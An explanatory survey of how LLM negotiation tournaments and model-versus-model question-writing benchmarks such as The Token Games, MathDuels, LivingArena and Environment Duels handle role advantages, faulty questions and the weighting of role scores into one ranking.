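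Zhang and colleagues cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations for the seller advantage. Models may have learned to ask high as sellers more strongly than to offer low as buyers. Alternatively, the game's price limits may leave sellers more room for an extreme opening offer. The three models with the largest seller advantage per deal also made the highest opening offers as sellers, which fits both explanations.

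The sellers' advantage depends partly on how it is measured. Sellers tended to hold out for better prices and closed slightly fewer deals. GLM-5.1 took 11.5 points more of the surplus per deal when selling than when buying, but it closed 90% of the possible deals as a seller and 100% as a buyer. Counting failed negotiations as zero reduces its seller advantage to 3.8 points.

### Opening offers, private information and developers

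Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) also found a seller advantage in a larger tournament, described in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Five models negotiated with one another and with themselves, as both buyer and seller. Each of the 25 pairings used the same 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. Even the weakest seller, DeepSeek-V3, averaged 49.6% of the surplus per deal, while the best buyer, o3, averaged 47.2%.

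The seller always posted the first price, as in the game that buyers tended to win, so going first isn't enough to explain either result. How the seller uses the opening matters more. The tournament's instructions included advice to start with aggressive offers. As a seller, o3 asked for about three times its cost, while the other models asked for about twice theirs.

The seller's advantage in negotiations varies between models. When models negotiated with themselves, the seller took 51.5% of the surplus with DeepSeek-V3, almost an even split, and 67.7% with o3.

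The historical price range may also have helped sellers. Both sides could look up an item's historical high and low prices, but the seller's cost was always below the low. Even a deal at the lowest recorded price therefore gave the seller a profit, and a buyer who treated the price history as a fair guide would tend to overpay.

The same game can favour buyers or sellers depending on which company's model plays it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models, in which the buyer had private information about demand. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. When the strongest models of different companies met, swapping their roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points.

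Which side opened mattered much less than how patient the instructions told each side to be. Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides split the surplus. The opening proposal, the models' capability and the type of buyer together accounted for the other 10%.

Private information can also shift the advantage to the side that lacks it. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the uninformed side took more of the surplus with all five models, whether it was buying or selling. With Claude Opus 4.7, an uninformed buyer finished 41 percentage points ahead of the informed seller.

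*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that giving information to the seller alone improved the buyer's result and slightly worsened the seller's. The sellers made concessions without getting anything of value in return.

The main differences between the four larger studies are these.

| Study | Who opens | Opponent | Score | Side that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Seller | Other models | Price above or below the midpoint | Buyer |
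| Bergemann and colleagues | Seller | Other models and itself | Share of surplus | Seller |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each side half the time | A fixed program | Share of surplus | Seller, for 12 of 13 models |
| Liang and Xu | Varies | Other models and itself | Share of surplus | Depends on the developer |

These results do not support a general rule about buyers and sellers. To find out which side a particular game favours, an organiser has to test it with the models in the ranking, and again when the models or instructions change.

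### How an uneven split names the wrong winner

The example below uses scores from the tournament with 15,000 negotiations. Each score is a model's average share of the surplus against all five opponents, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Model | As buyer | As seller | Half of each | Uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% | 60.0% | 57.2% (sells 40% of the time) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% | 55.0% | 57.3% (sells 60% of the time) |

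The model o3 is better in both roles and leads by five points when each model buys and sells equally often. Now suppose the schedule makes Gemini 2.5 Pro the seller in 60% of its negotiations and o3 the seller in only 40%. Their scores become

$$\text{Gemini 2.5 Pro: } 0.4 \times 43.4 + 0.6 \times 66.6 = 57.3$$

$$\text{o3: } 0.6 \times 46.3 + 0.4 \times 73.6 = 57.2$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro comes out ahead, although it is worse at both jobs.

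With a more extreme split, even a much weaker model can win. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0% as a buyer, the lowest in the tournament, but 54.7% as a seller. If it only sold and o3 only bought, Gemini 2.5 Flash would lead by more than eight points.

Such a split can arise by accident when matches crash more often in one role, or when a new model joins late and plays most of its early matches on one side.

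### Evening out the sides

In chess, the remedy for White's first-move advantage is to have both opponents play White equally often. But a language model set to give nearly repeatable answers may play almost the same game repeatedly, so that twenty games provide little more information than two. Testers of chess programs avoid this by starting from many opening positions and playing each one twice, with the colours reversed the second time so that an opening that favours White helps both contestants equally.

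The equivalent in a negotiation is to swap roles in the same scenario. Model A sells an item to model B, then B sells the same item to A, with the seller's cost and the buyer's spending limit unchanged. This balances the difficulty of the item as well as the roles. If the models sold different items, one might sell only items with a wide gap between cost and limit, where a good deal is easier to get.

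Exchanging roles does not show why one side has an advantage. If the seller always opens, each model plays one match as a seller who opens and one as a buyer who replies, so the effects of selling and opening cannot be separated. Separating them takes four versions, in which each model plays both buyer and seller, opening in one version and replying in another. TERMS-Bench uses this design and found that the models' shares of the surplus differed by about as much when the counterpart opened as when the models opened, so the differences did not come only from their opening offers. The two-match exchange is enough for a fair ranking if sellers also open in real use.

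Card games need one more correction, because a player can win by being dealt better cards. In a mirrored deal, two models play the same hand twice and swap cards and seats the second time. If A wins 60 chips with the better cards and B then wins 45 with them, A is 15 chips ahead over the two hands, or 7.5 per hand.

More generally, let A's result on a hand be *m* + *L* + *e*, where *m* is A's average edge over B, *L* is the luck of the cards and seat, and *e* is all other chance. After the exchange, the luck has the opposite sign, so the average of the two hands is

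$$\frac{(m+L+e_1)+(m-L+e_2)}{2}=m+\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}$$

In a mirrored match, the models play each deal twice and swap cards the second time, so that the luck of the deal cancels. If that luck causes 80% of the variance in results and cancels completely, the match needs only a fifth as many hands for the same precision. In practice the cancellation is incomplete, because two models can play the same cards very differently. The models must also start the second hand with no memory of the first, which is easy to arrange for language models and hard for people.

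Rating models separately on each side reveals differences that a combined score would hide. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and second as both buyers and sellers, but the other three models changed places. DeepSeek-V3 was third among buyers and last among sellers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was last among buyers and a close fourth among sellers. Combining the two ratings into one score requires a separate decision about how to weight them.

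Kaggle Game Arena faces all of these problems. Its chess leaderboard is based on a hundred or more games per pair, enough for each model to play about fifty with each colour. Poker adds the luck of the cards, which mirrored deals can largely remove when only two models play.

Werewolf is harder to balance because it has teams and hidden roles. In a game with eight players and two werewolves, there are 28 possible pairs of werewolves. If eight models play one game with each pair as the werewolves, every model is a werewolf in 7 games and on the villagers' side in 21. In a plain win rate, a model's ability to find werewolves then counts three times as much as its ability to avoid being found.

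Random roles can also distort the ranking. If werewolves win 40% of games, a model of average ability in both roles will win, on average, 53% of its games if it is a werewolf 35% of the time and 57% if it is a werewolf 15% of the time, a four-point difference unrelated to how well it plays.

A Werewolf rating can correct for this by giving each model one strength as a werewolf, *a*, and another as a villager, *b*. A simple version of the Bradley–Terry model for teams uses the averages on each side:

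$$\log\frac{P(\text{werewolves win})}{P(\text{villagers win})}=g+\bar a_{\text{werewolves}}-\bar b_{\text{villagers}}$$

Here *g* is the advantage of the werewolves' side when the two teams are equally strong. The fit can separate the strengths of teammates only if the teams change from game to game. If two models were always werewolves together, the results would show their combined strength but not how much each contributed.

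## Tests in which one model questions and another answers

In 1535 the Italian mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior each left thirty sealed problems with a notary for the other to solve. Tartaglia recounts the contest in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*. Katscher's *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation* (2011) explains that Fior's problems all led to one type of cubic equation, so Tartaglia, who had found the general rule eight days before the deadline, solved them all in two hours, while Fior could not answer Tartaglia's varied problems.

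Several benchmarks now have each language model write questions for its rivals and answer theirs. The organiser therefore needs no human examiners, and the questions can get harder as the models improve. However, some questions may be faulty because they have no answer or several, or because the model that wrote them has the wrong answer.

### Why fixed roles mix two abilities

Suppose model A writes all the questions and model B answers them. A wins a round only if its question is sound and B gets it wrong. If *v* is the share of A's questions that are sound, and *h* is the share of those that B fails, then

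$$P(A \text{ wins}) = v\,h$$

A wins 20% of rounds both as a careful examiner with fairly easy questions (*v* = 1, *h* = 0.2) and as a careless examiner with hard ones (*v* = 0.4, *h* = 0.5). The result also depends on B's ability, because *h* falls when B answers better.

Letting both models play both roles makes the contest fair, but it doesn't show whether a weak questioner wrote faulty questions or easy ones. The organiser therefore has to count faulty questions separately. In The Token Games, for example, GPT-5.5 did worse as a puzzle writer at low reasoning effort, mostly because of faulty puzzles. It gave a wrong solution to 66% of its own puzzles at low effort, compared with 10% at high effort.

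### The Token Games: alternating turns

A puzzle in The Token Games is a short program that takes an input and returns true or false. A model solves it by finding an input that makes the program return true. Henniger and Poesia run each round as follows.

1. The writer sees the earlier puzzles of the duel and their results. It writes a new puzzle and supplies its own solution.
2. A computer runs the puzzle on that solution. If it doesn't return true, the opponent gets a point and the round ends.
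3. Otherwise the opponent receives the puzzle, without the history or the writer's notes, and proposes an input.
4. If the input works, the round is a draw. If it fails, the writer gets a point.
5. The models swap roles. After 14 rounds, seven in each role, the model with more points wins.

Any input that works counts, even if it differs from the intended one. DeepSeek V3.2 once wrote a puzzle whose intended solution required some number theory, but GPT-5.5 found that the number 1 also worked.

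A model scores when its opponent fails to solve a puzzle it wrote or when its opponent writes a faulty puzzle. Solving a puzzle earns no points but prevents the writer from scoring.

### MathDuels: an exam that every model helps to write

MathDuels is closer to an exam than to a duel, because all the models write problems before any of them starts solving.

1. Each model writes 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics. For each problem it first writes instructions for setting a hard problem, then follows them, and then tries to make the result harder.
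2. Every other model attempts the problem, and a program compares its answer with the author's.
3. If any answer differs from the author's, GPT-5.4 checks whether the problem has exactly one correct answer. It removes the problem if not. Otherwise it picks the correct answer, which can replace the author's.
4. A statistical fit estimates the ability of each solver and the difficulty of each problem.

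The models that write the problems never see how their rivals perform, but the difficulty of their problems still depends heavily on the procedure. Xu and colleagues tested this with the four strongest problem writers. Solvers gave wrong answers 5.1% of the time when the writers produced problems in a single step, 9.5% when the writers first wrote instructions, and 25.0% when they also tried to make the problems harder. A model's rating as a problem writer therefore measures how well it writes under one particular procedure.

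The fit uses the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. If solver *m* has ability *s*ₘ and problem *p* has difficulty *d*ₚ, then

$$P(m \text{ solves } p)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_m-d_p)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a problem in place of the second contestant.

MathDuels needs a Rasch model because no contestant answers its own problems, so each is scored on a slightly different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems, which its rivals solved only 62.9% of the time on average. If a rival of equal ability solved 63% of Gemini's problems and 90% of all the others, it would score about 88.5% overall, while Gemini would score 90% only because it skipped its own 30 problems. The Rasch model corrects for this by accounting for each problem's difficulty.

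When every solver gets a problem right, the fit has no best estimate of its difficulty, because lowering the estimate always makes the results slightly more probable. Xu and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the difficulty, which keeps the estimate finite. But every solver got the same 39% of the valid problems right, and the estimated difficulty of those problems depends partly on the size of the penalty. Each model's rating as a problem writer also depends partly on the penalty, since it is the average difficulty of the problems the model wrote.

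The Rasch model also gives each problem a single difficulty for all solvers. That is reasonable when questioners know nothing about their opponents, but it would fit less well if a questioner looked for a particular opponent's weaknesses, as in *LivingArena*.

### LivingArena: questions aimed at one opponent

In *LivingArena*, one model asks all ten questions in a match, and the two models swap roles in a separate match. Each round has four steps.

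1. The questioner sees its earlier questions, the opponent's full answers and the judges' decisions. It writes a new question, a reference answer and a procedure for checking that answer.
2. Three outside models, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2, examine all of this. If any of them rejects the question, the questioner loses a point and the round ends.
3. The answerer sees only the question.
4. The three judges compare its answer with the reference, and the majority decides. A correct answer earns the answerer a point, and a wrong one earns the questioner up to a point.

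Questioners use their opponents' answers when choosing what to ask next. After an opponent failed a question, the next question stayed in the same subject 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. The answerer is instructed to sound confident even when guessing, so that it doesn't reveal where it is weak.

### Environment Duels: games with a hint

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces questions with small text games. Each game has a limit of 24 actions and a hidden state that the player has to work out from what happens. The game's author also writes a hint, and aims for a game that good players lose without the hint and win with it.

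1. The author plans the game and the hint and then writes the code. A program tests the code, and a fresh session of the same model reviews the game.
2. All nine contestants, including the author, play four versions of the game, each once with the hint and once without.
3. The author sees anonymous results and three pairs of recorded attempts. It may revise the game and the hint once.
4. All nine contestants play again, and only these results count.

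A game's difficulty is the share of attempts that fail without the hint. Its hint lift is the pass rate with the hint minus the pass rate without it. If players pass 70% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the difficulty is 30% and the hint lift is 15 percentage points.

The revision made the games harder without making them more obscure. The average pass rate without the hint fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, but the pass rate with the hint stayed at about 92%, so the hint lift rose from 6.3 to 13.4 points.

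### What happens to a faulty question

The four protocols differ in what they show each side and in what a faulty question costs.

| | The Token Games | MathDuels | LivingArena | Environment Duels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner sees | Earlier puzzles and results | Only the subject area | The opponent's earlier answers | Nothing at first, then others' attempts |
| Answerer sees | The puzzle | The problem | The question | The game, plus the hint in half the attempts |
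| Who checks the question | A program | One model, if answers differ | Three models, before the answer | A program and the author, with a later audit |
| Cost of a faulty question | The opponent gets a point | None, but the problem doesn't count | The questioner loses a point | Repair or a new design |
| Are models scored on their own questions? | No | No | No | Yes |

The protocols also differ in what counts as faulty. In MathDuels, Kimi K2.5 asked how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. It gave the answer as 199, but the correct answer is 98. The question is clear, so the checking model replaced the answer and kept the problem. In LivingArena the questioner should lose a point for the same mistake, and in The Token Games a wrong solution always earns the opponent a point.

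This is one reason the rates of faulty questions aren't comparable. Xu and colleagues removed 11 of 570 problems, about 2%. The judges in *LivingArena* rejected about 16% of questions, and 28.2% of the puzzles in The Token Games came with a wrong solution.

MathDuels limits the reward for such mistakes. If a model answers its own problem incorrectly, the problem counts towards that model's rating as no harder than the average problem that the model answered correctly. Otherwise a model could improve its rating by writing problems too hard for it to solve.

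Penalties affect how much risk a questioner should take. A LivingArena questioner gains a point with probability *vh* and loses one with probability 1 − *v*, ignoring the smaller rewards for repeatedly exposing the same weakness. It comes out ahead only if

$$v>\frac{1}{1+h}$$

If a model's sound questions defeat the opponent 20% of the time, more than 83% of its questions must be sound for it to score above zero as a questioner. Only three of the ten models did so. A model that asked only sound, easy questions would have scored zero and placed fourth.

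The incentive changes when the aim is to win the match. A faulty question takes a point from the questioner and an easy one gives a point to the answerer, so both change the score difference by one point. The questioner should therefore maximise *vh*, regardless of how often the judges reject its questions. The Token Games scores the two cases differently, with an easy puzzle leading to a draw and a faulty one giving the opponent a point.

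Scores can also depend on whether models answer their own questions. In Environment Duels, a model's attempts at its own games count towards their difficulty. With nine players, a model that always lost its own games would score 11 points higher on difficulty than one that always won them, even if the other players did equally well on both models' games. Excluding those attempts would remove this advantage for weak players.

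*SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the model that writes a task to solve it too. A coding agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it for its opponent to repair. The task enters the contest only if the visible tests still pass, hidden tests detect the bug, and a fresh session of the same agent can repair it without knowing that a bug exists. If the agent fails five times to produce a valid task, the task counts as missing and the opponent wins it. The repair requirement keeps out unsolvable tasks, but it also excludes any bug that the agent can't find itself.

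In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had models write programs for one another and predict their output, and required each model to answer its own questions too. They found that models can write questions that suit their own abilities, so a question isn't necessarily fair just because the model that wrote it can answer it.

A set of sound questions can also be too narrow. Once Tartaglia had the rule for one of Fior's problems, he could solve all thirty, so the set tested little more than a single question would have. SKATE rejects a question that is too similar to one the same model asked before. SWE-Duel requires each new task to involve a different part of the project. LivingArena lets a questioner return to a subject. Except in the last two rounds, however, it awards only half a point for the third success on that subject and 0.2 points for each later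 one.

### Are good answerers also good questioners?

In most of these tests, models that answer well also tend to question well, but the correlation is far from perfect. The correlations for MathDuels and SWE-Duel are calculated from the published scores in each role.

| Test | Contestants | Rank correlation between roles | Best answerer | Best questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Token Games | 18 | 0.81 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
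| LivingArena | 10 | 0.76 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| MathDuels | 19 | 0.59 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| SWE-Duel | 11 | 0.55 | GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI | Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent |

Including very weak models makes the correlation between writing and solving performance look stronger, because they do badly in both roles. The Token Games included GPT-4o, which finished last as both writer and solver. Among the 11 models with the highest overall ratings, the correlation is only about 0.64.

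In *LivingArena*, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its opponents' questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, the highest share of any contestant. That put it sixth as an answerer and last as a questioner. Across all ten models, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.758.

| Model | Answers correct | Own questions rejected | Own questions that defeated the opponent |
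|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.6% | 9.7% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.6% | 13.1% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 30.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.7% | 17.8% | 8.6% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash answered almost as well as GPT-5.5, and most of its questions were sound, but they were rarely difficult for the models answering them. The rejected questions in the tournament were often carelessly written. Some came with calculations that contradicted the reference answer, and others asked for the output of code without naming the language. In other cases the questioner noticed a flaw while checking its work and corrected the reasoning, but left the question unchanged.

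In The Token Games, the models that wrote puzzles failed to win 83.7% of their rounds. Opponents solved 55.6% of all puzzles, and the writer supplied a wrong solution for another 28.2%. The rates of both kinds of failure vary widely between models.

| Model | Own solution wrong | Valid puzzles the opponent failed | Rounds won as writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.2% | 64.3% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7% | 42.3% | 38.2% |
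| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 24.1% | 11.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash won similar shares of their rounds for opposite reasons. Sonnet wrote valid puzzles that were mostly too easy, while Gemini wrote harder ones and got about half of its own solutions wrong.

Henniger and Poesia conclude that creating good puzzles is much harder than solving them. The 83.7% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a writer wins only when the solver fails, so good solvers make writers unsuccessful however well the puzzles are made. The wrong solutions are better evidence, because those failures don't depend on the opponent. The high failure rate is also compatible with the correlation of 0.81, since writing can be the harder role for every model while the same models do best in both.

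In MathDuels, Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as an author. Its problems tended to be textbook exercises, such as one on roots of unity that every solver got right. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote problems with no obvious method. One was to count the groups of order 2024 with a certain property, and fewer than half of the models solved it.

Models' rankings as players and as game authors differed most clearly in Environment Duels. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two best players, but as authors neither ranked higher than fourth for difficulty or seventh for hint lift. Three smaller models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, took the top three places for difficulty. Each model wrote only ten games, so a few unusually hard ones could shift its difficulty rank by several places.

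Training is one possible explanation, since DeepSeek's developers report that they trained V4.1 Flash extensively on tasks and environments that other agents had built. Strong authors may also write hints that only strong players can use. Hints by the strongest group of models turned 17.7% of the weakest group's successful attempts into failures, compared with at most 7.7% for other authors' hints. Jin and colleagues also suggest that the best players learn less from feedback, since GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed its games after seeing the results. But across all nine models, playing ability had almost no correlation (0.10) with the change in pass rate after revision.

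Questioning ability can also depend on the software around the model. In SWE-Duel, Claude Opus 4.8 won 27.3% of its turns as an author when it ran in mini-swe-agent and 7.3% in Claude Code. Missing tasks count as losses for the author, so part of this gap may come from tasks it never completed. As a solver, it won 88.7% of its turns in mini-swe-agent and 87.3% in Claude Code, so a test of solving alone would have shown almost no difference between the two setups.

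### A real weakness or an odd question?

A model may fail a question because it lacks an ability or because something about the question is strange. It can also fail a sound puzzle for a trivial reason. In The Token Games, Claude Opus 4.8 exactly matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's own solution to one puzzle, but lost the round because it put the answer in backticks, which are used to format code.

*LivingArena* tests whether failures recur. Each pair of models played four games. The first two show which subjects an answerer failed in at least once, and the last two show how it did on new questions in those subjects and in the remaining subjects.

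| Who wrote the new questions | Failures where the answerer had failed before | Failures where it had not |
|---|---|---|
| The same questioner | 31.4% | 7.1% |
| Another questioner | 18.3% | 3.6% |

The second row is the more important test. Answerers failed about five times as often where they had failed before, even when a different questioner wrote the new questions. This should not happen if the first failures came only from one questioner's odd style. The gap was 24 percentage points when the same questioner returned and 15 with a different one, which suggests that some of the failures depended on the questioner.

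The test is less convincing as evidence of weakness in a particular subject, because the figures combine all ten answerers, which differ greatly in ability. GPT-5.2, which ran without reasoning, got a third of its questions wrong, while GPT-5.5 got 1.4% wrong. A model that fails a third of the time in every subject will soon have failed in all of them, so nearly all of its later failures will count as recurrences, even though it has no weak subject. Comparing subjects within each model would separate general weakness from a gap in one subject.

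In The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia checked whether puzzles that defeated one opponent were also hard for other models. They gave the valid puzzles to the same three solvers, Qwen3.8 27B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4 Fast. For each writer, they compared these solvers' failure rate with its opponents' failure rate in the duels. The rank correlations between the two rates were 0.87 to 0.98 for the individual solvers and 0.99 for their average. The duels therefore measured how hard a writer's puzzles were in general and depended little on chance features of particular opponents.

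However, puzzles can be hard for everyone without testing reasoning. A hash function turns a text into a code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A writer could pick a random password, publish its code and ask for the password. The puzzle would have a valid solution, but every solver would fail. This matters because 48% of GPT-5.4's puzzles involved hashing.

To check for this, Henniger and Poesia asked each writer to solve its own puzzles again without its notes. GPT-5.4 solved 83% of its valid puzzles. GPT-5.4 and its opponent both failed to solve 99 of them. These make up almost a quarter of GPT-5.4's wins as a writer, and removing them would reduce the share of rounds it won from 60% to about 46%. The same correction would leave GPT-5.5 at about 36%, so GPT-5.4 would still be the best writer.

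Another way to test whether questions measure something useful is to train a model on them. Jin and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.8-27B, each on 200 games by one of four authors, and tested them on five unrelated benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol's games raised the average score by 2.0 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had written the hardest games in the duel, but its games raised the average by only 0.1 points. With four authors this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a hard game isn't necessarily useful for training.

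### When the checkers share a mistake

All of these tests assume that the questions are sound. In The Token Games, a program checks the solution, so one almost certainly exists. LivingArena relies on three language models as judges, and they may share misconceptions. If each judge independently misses 20% of faulty questions, all three miss only 0.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss 20%, the same share as a single judge.

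If a reference answer is wrong and the error goes undetected, an opponent that answers correctly loses the point, and the questioner is rewarded for its own mistake. These mistakes also matter when measuring the best answerers, because their error rates are very low. The judges marked GPT-5.5 wrong on only 1.4% of questions. If 1% of the accepted questions had a wrong reference answer, they could explain most of those errors.

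The recurrence test doesn't rule this out. In tournaments restricted to one subject, the judges rejected 39.6% of questions about logic but only 14.4% about the humanities and social sciences. The judges probably also miss more faulty questions in subjects where models write more of them. Answerers would then keep failing in the same subjects, whoever wrote the questions.

Agreement between checkers is only partly reassuring, because they can make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro repeat GPT-5.4's checks on 414 MathDuels problems. The two models agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time, and they chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. Xu and colleagues examined the two disagreements about answers by hand and found that each model had been wrong once. They did not check the answers on which both models agreed, so they would have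 missed any mistake the models shared.

The audit in Environment Duels has a similar gap. Jin and colleagues examined a version of a game only if all nine models failed it with the hint or all nine failed it without the hint. That happened in three of 360 cases, and all three were faulty. In one, the stated rule for temperature changes did not match the code. The audit would have missed a game with the same kind of fault if at least one model had won it by luck in each condition.

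Human reviewers can catch errors that models share. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), a benchmark about indirect and playful Chinese online comments, people reviewed 6,395 questions written by eight models and removed 1,660, or 26%. LivingArena's judges rejected 16%. The difference doesn't show that the judges are too lenient, because interpreting a joke leaves more room for dispute than solving a calculation.

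*LivingArena* acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically checked its accepted questions using experts or tools. Such an audit need not be large. If experts found no faults in 300 accepted questions chosen at random, the organiser could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all accepted questions were faulty.

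## Combining role scores into one ranking

Once every model has questioned and answered equally often, each has a score for each role. Most organisers merge the two into a joint score so that they can publish one ranking. The equal schedule gives every model the same opportunities, but the scoring rule determines how much each role counts, and sometimes nobody has consciously chosen the weights.

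### Weights hidden in a scoring rule

The Token Games scores the two roles differently, even though each model writes as many puzzles as it receives. A solved puzzle is a draw, so good solving can only prevent a loss.

Henniger and Poesia found that the ranking from whole duels is almost identical to the ranking from puzzle writing alone, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98. Some of that agreement would arise under any rule, because good solvers in this tournament also tend to be good writers. The effect of the rule is easier to see in the results of two models with different weaknesses.

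| Over 714 rounds in each role | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5, low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Own puzzles that the opponent failed | 13 | 68 |
| Own puzzles that the opponent solved | 678 | 172 |
| Own faulty puzzles | 23 | 474 |
| Opponents' puzzles it solved | 374 | 442 |
| Opponents' puzzles it failed | 164 | 53 |
| Opponents' faulty puzzles | 176 | 219 |
| Points for minus points against | +2 | −240 |
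| The same, if solving earned a point | −302 | +30 |

By share of rounds won, GPT-5.5 at low effort ranks above Haiku both as a writer (12th vs. 16th) and as a solver (5th vs. 15th), yet Haiku finished higher overall (11th vs. 14th). Writers lose a point for a faulty puzzle but not for an easy one, so Haiku's easy but sound puzzles did little harm to its score.

If solving a puzzle earned a point, an easy puzzle would hurt its writer as much as a faulty one, and GPT-5.5 would lead on the same rounds. This only illustrates the rule's effect, because the ratings use duels won rather than total points, and the models might write different puzzles under a different rule. Neither rule is wrong. The draw rule rewards writers for checking their work, while the alternative pushes them harder to write difficult puzzles.

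*LivingArena* gives a point for a correct answer. Its joint Elo ratings closely follow performance in both roles, with rank correlations of 0.90 for answer accuracy and 0.87 for the questioner's score. But the joint result reflects faulty questions less than the questioner's score does, because a rejected question and an easy one have the same effect on who wins the match.

The joint ranking therefore depends mainly on how often a model defeats its opponents as questioner and how often they defeat it as answerer. Subtracting an estimate of the second rate from the first puts all ten models in the same order as their joint Elo ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked last as a questioner but sixth in the joint ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked seventh because it answered less accurately, even though it defeated its opponents with about twice the share of its questions and had far fewer questions rejected.

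### When GPT-5.4 would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro

In MathDuels, Xu and colleagues explicitly give the solver and author ratings equal weight in the average, so that writing problems counts as much as solving them. This puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first, although GPT-5.4 is the better solver.

| Model | Solver rating | Author rating | Joint rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |

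Let *w* be the weight on solving, so that writing has the weight 1 − *w*. GPT-5.4 leads by 54 points as a solver and trails by 151 as an author. The two models tie when

$$54\,w = 151\,(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{151}{54+151}\approx 0.737$$

GPT-5.4 comes first only if solving counts for more than about 74% of the joint rating. The 95% intervals for the two joint ratings are 144 and 177 points wide, so the gap between the author ratings could plausibly be off by 50 points. That would move the threshold to 65% or 79%, depending on the direction of the error.

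There is a better argument for equal weights than a wish to treat the roles alike. In the Rasch model, the log-odds that a solver succeeds depend on its ability *s* minus the problem's difficulty *d*. Suppose models *i* and *j* exchange problems, each of its author's average difficulty. The difference between their log-odds of success is

$$(s_i-d_j)-(s_j-d_i)=(s_i+d_i)-(s_j+d_j)$$

When two models try to solve each other's problems, the one with the higher sum of solver and author ratings has the better chance. An equally weighted average of the two ratings gives the same ranking. GPT-5.4's solver rating exceeds Gemini's author rating by 644 points, while Gemini's solver rating exceeds GPT-5.4's author rating by 741, so Gemini should do better.

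### Equal weights are not equal influence

Solver ratings in MathDuels range from 1264 to 2268, a spread of about 1,000 points, while author ratings span only about 600. Solving therefore has more influence on a model's final rank, even when the two roles are weighted equally.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe a way to measure this influence that comes from educational testing. If *y* is the joint score, *x*ₖ a contestant's score in role *k*, and *w*ₖ the declared weight of that role, the role's effective weight is

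$$\varepsilon_k=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(y,\,w_kx_k)}{\operatorname{var}(y)}$$

For the 19 models in MathDuels, the effective weights are about 63% for solving and 37% for writing. Effective weights can be negative, so Paruolo and colleagues prefer a measure that equals the squared correlation between each part and the total when the relationship is linear. Solving scores 0.87 on that measure and writing scores 0.71. These add up to more than 1 because models that solve well also tend to write well.

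The problem is common outside AI. Paruolo and colleagues found that in six indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, a component's stated weight rarely matched its actual influence.

The usual remedy is to standardise the scores by dividing each role score by its standard deviation before averaging. In MathDuels this is equivalent to weighting solving at about 40%. Gemini 3 Flash then passes Claude Opus 4.6 for fourth place and Kimi K2.5 passes Qwen 3.5 for ninth, while the other 15 models keep their ranks.

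Standardising two equally weighted scores gives them equal influence on the total, but this does not always work for three or more. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who gives equal weight to standardised scores for publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications. A contest with three role scores could have the same problem if two of them largely measured the same ability.

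In *Purely analytic composites*, Beauducel and Kock (2026) correct for such overlap by multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the scores' correlation matrix. In the dean's case, publications keep a weight of 1 while teaching and administration each get about 0.59, so all three correlate equally with the total.

It isn't clear that an organiser should equalise the roles' influence, however, because that influence depends on which models take part. In MathDuels, Gemini 3 Flash at low effort has a solver rating 236 points below that of the next-weakest solver. Without it, the effective weights would be 56% and 44% instead of 63% and 37%. Standardising the scores would therefore change the value of a solver point whenever a model joined or left. Paruolo and colleagues raise the same objection for indices published every year.

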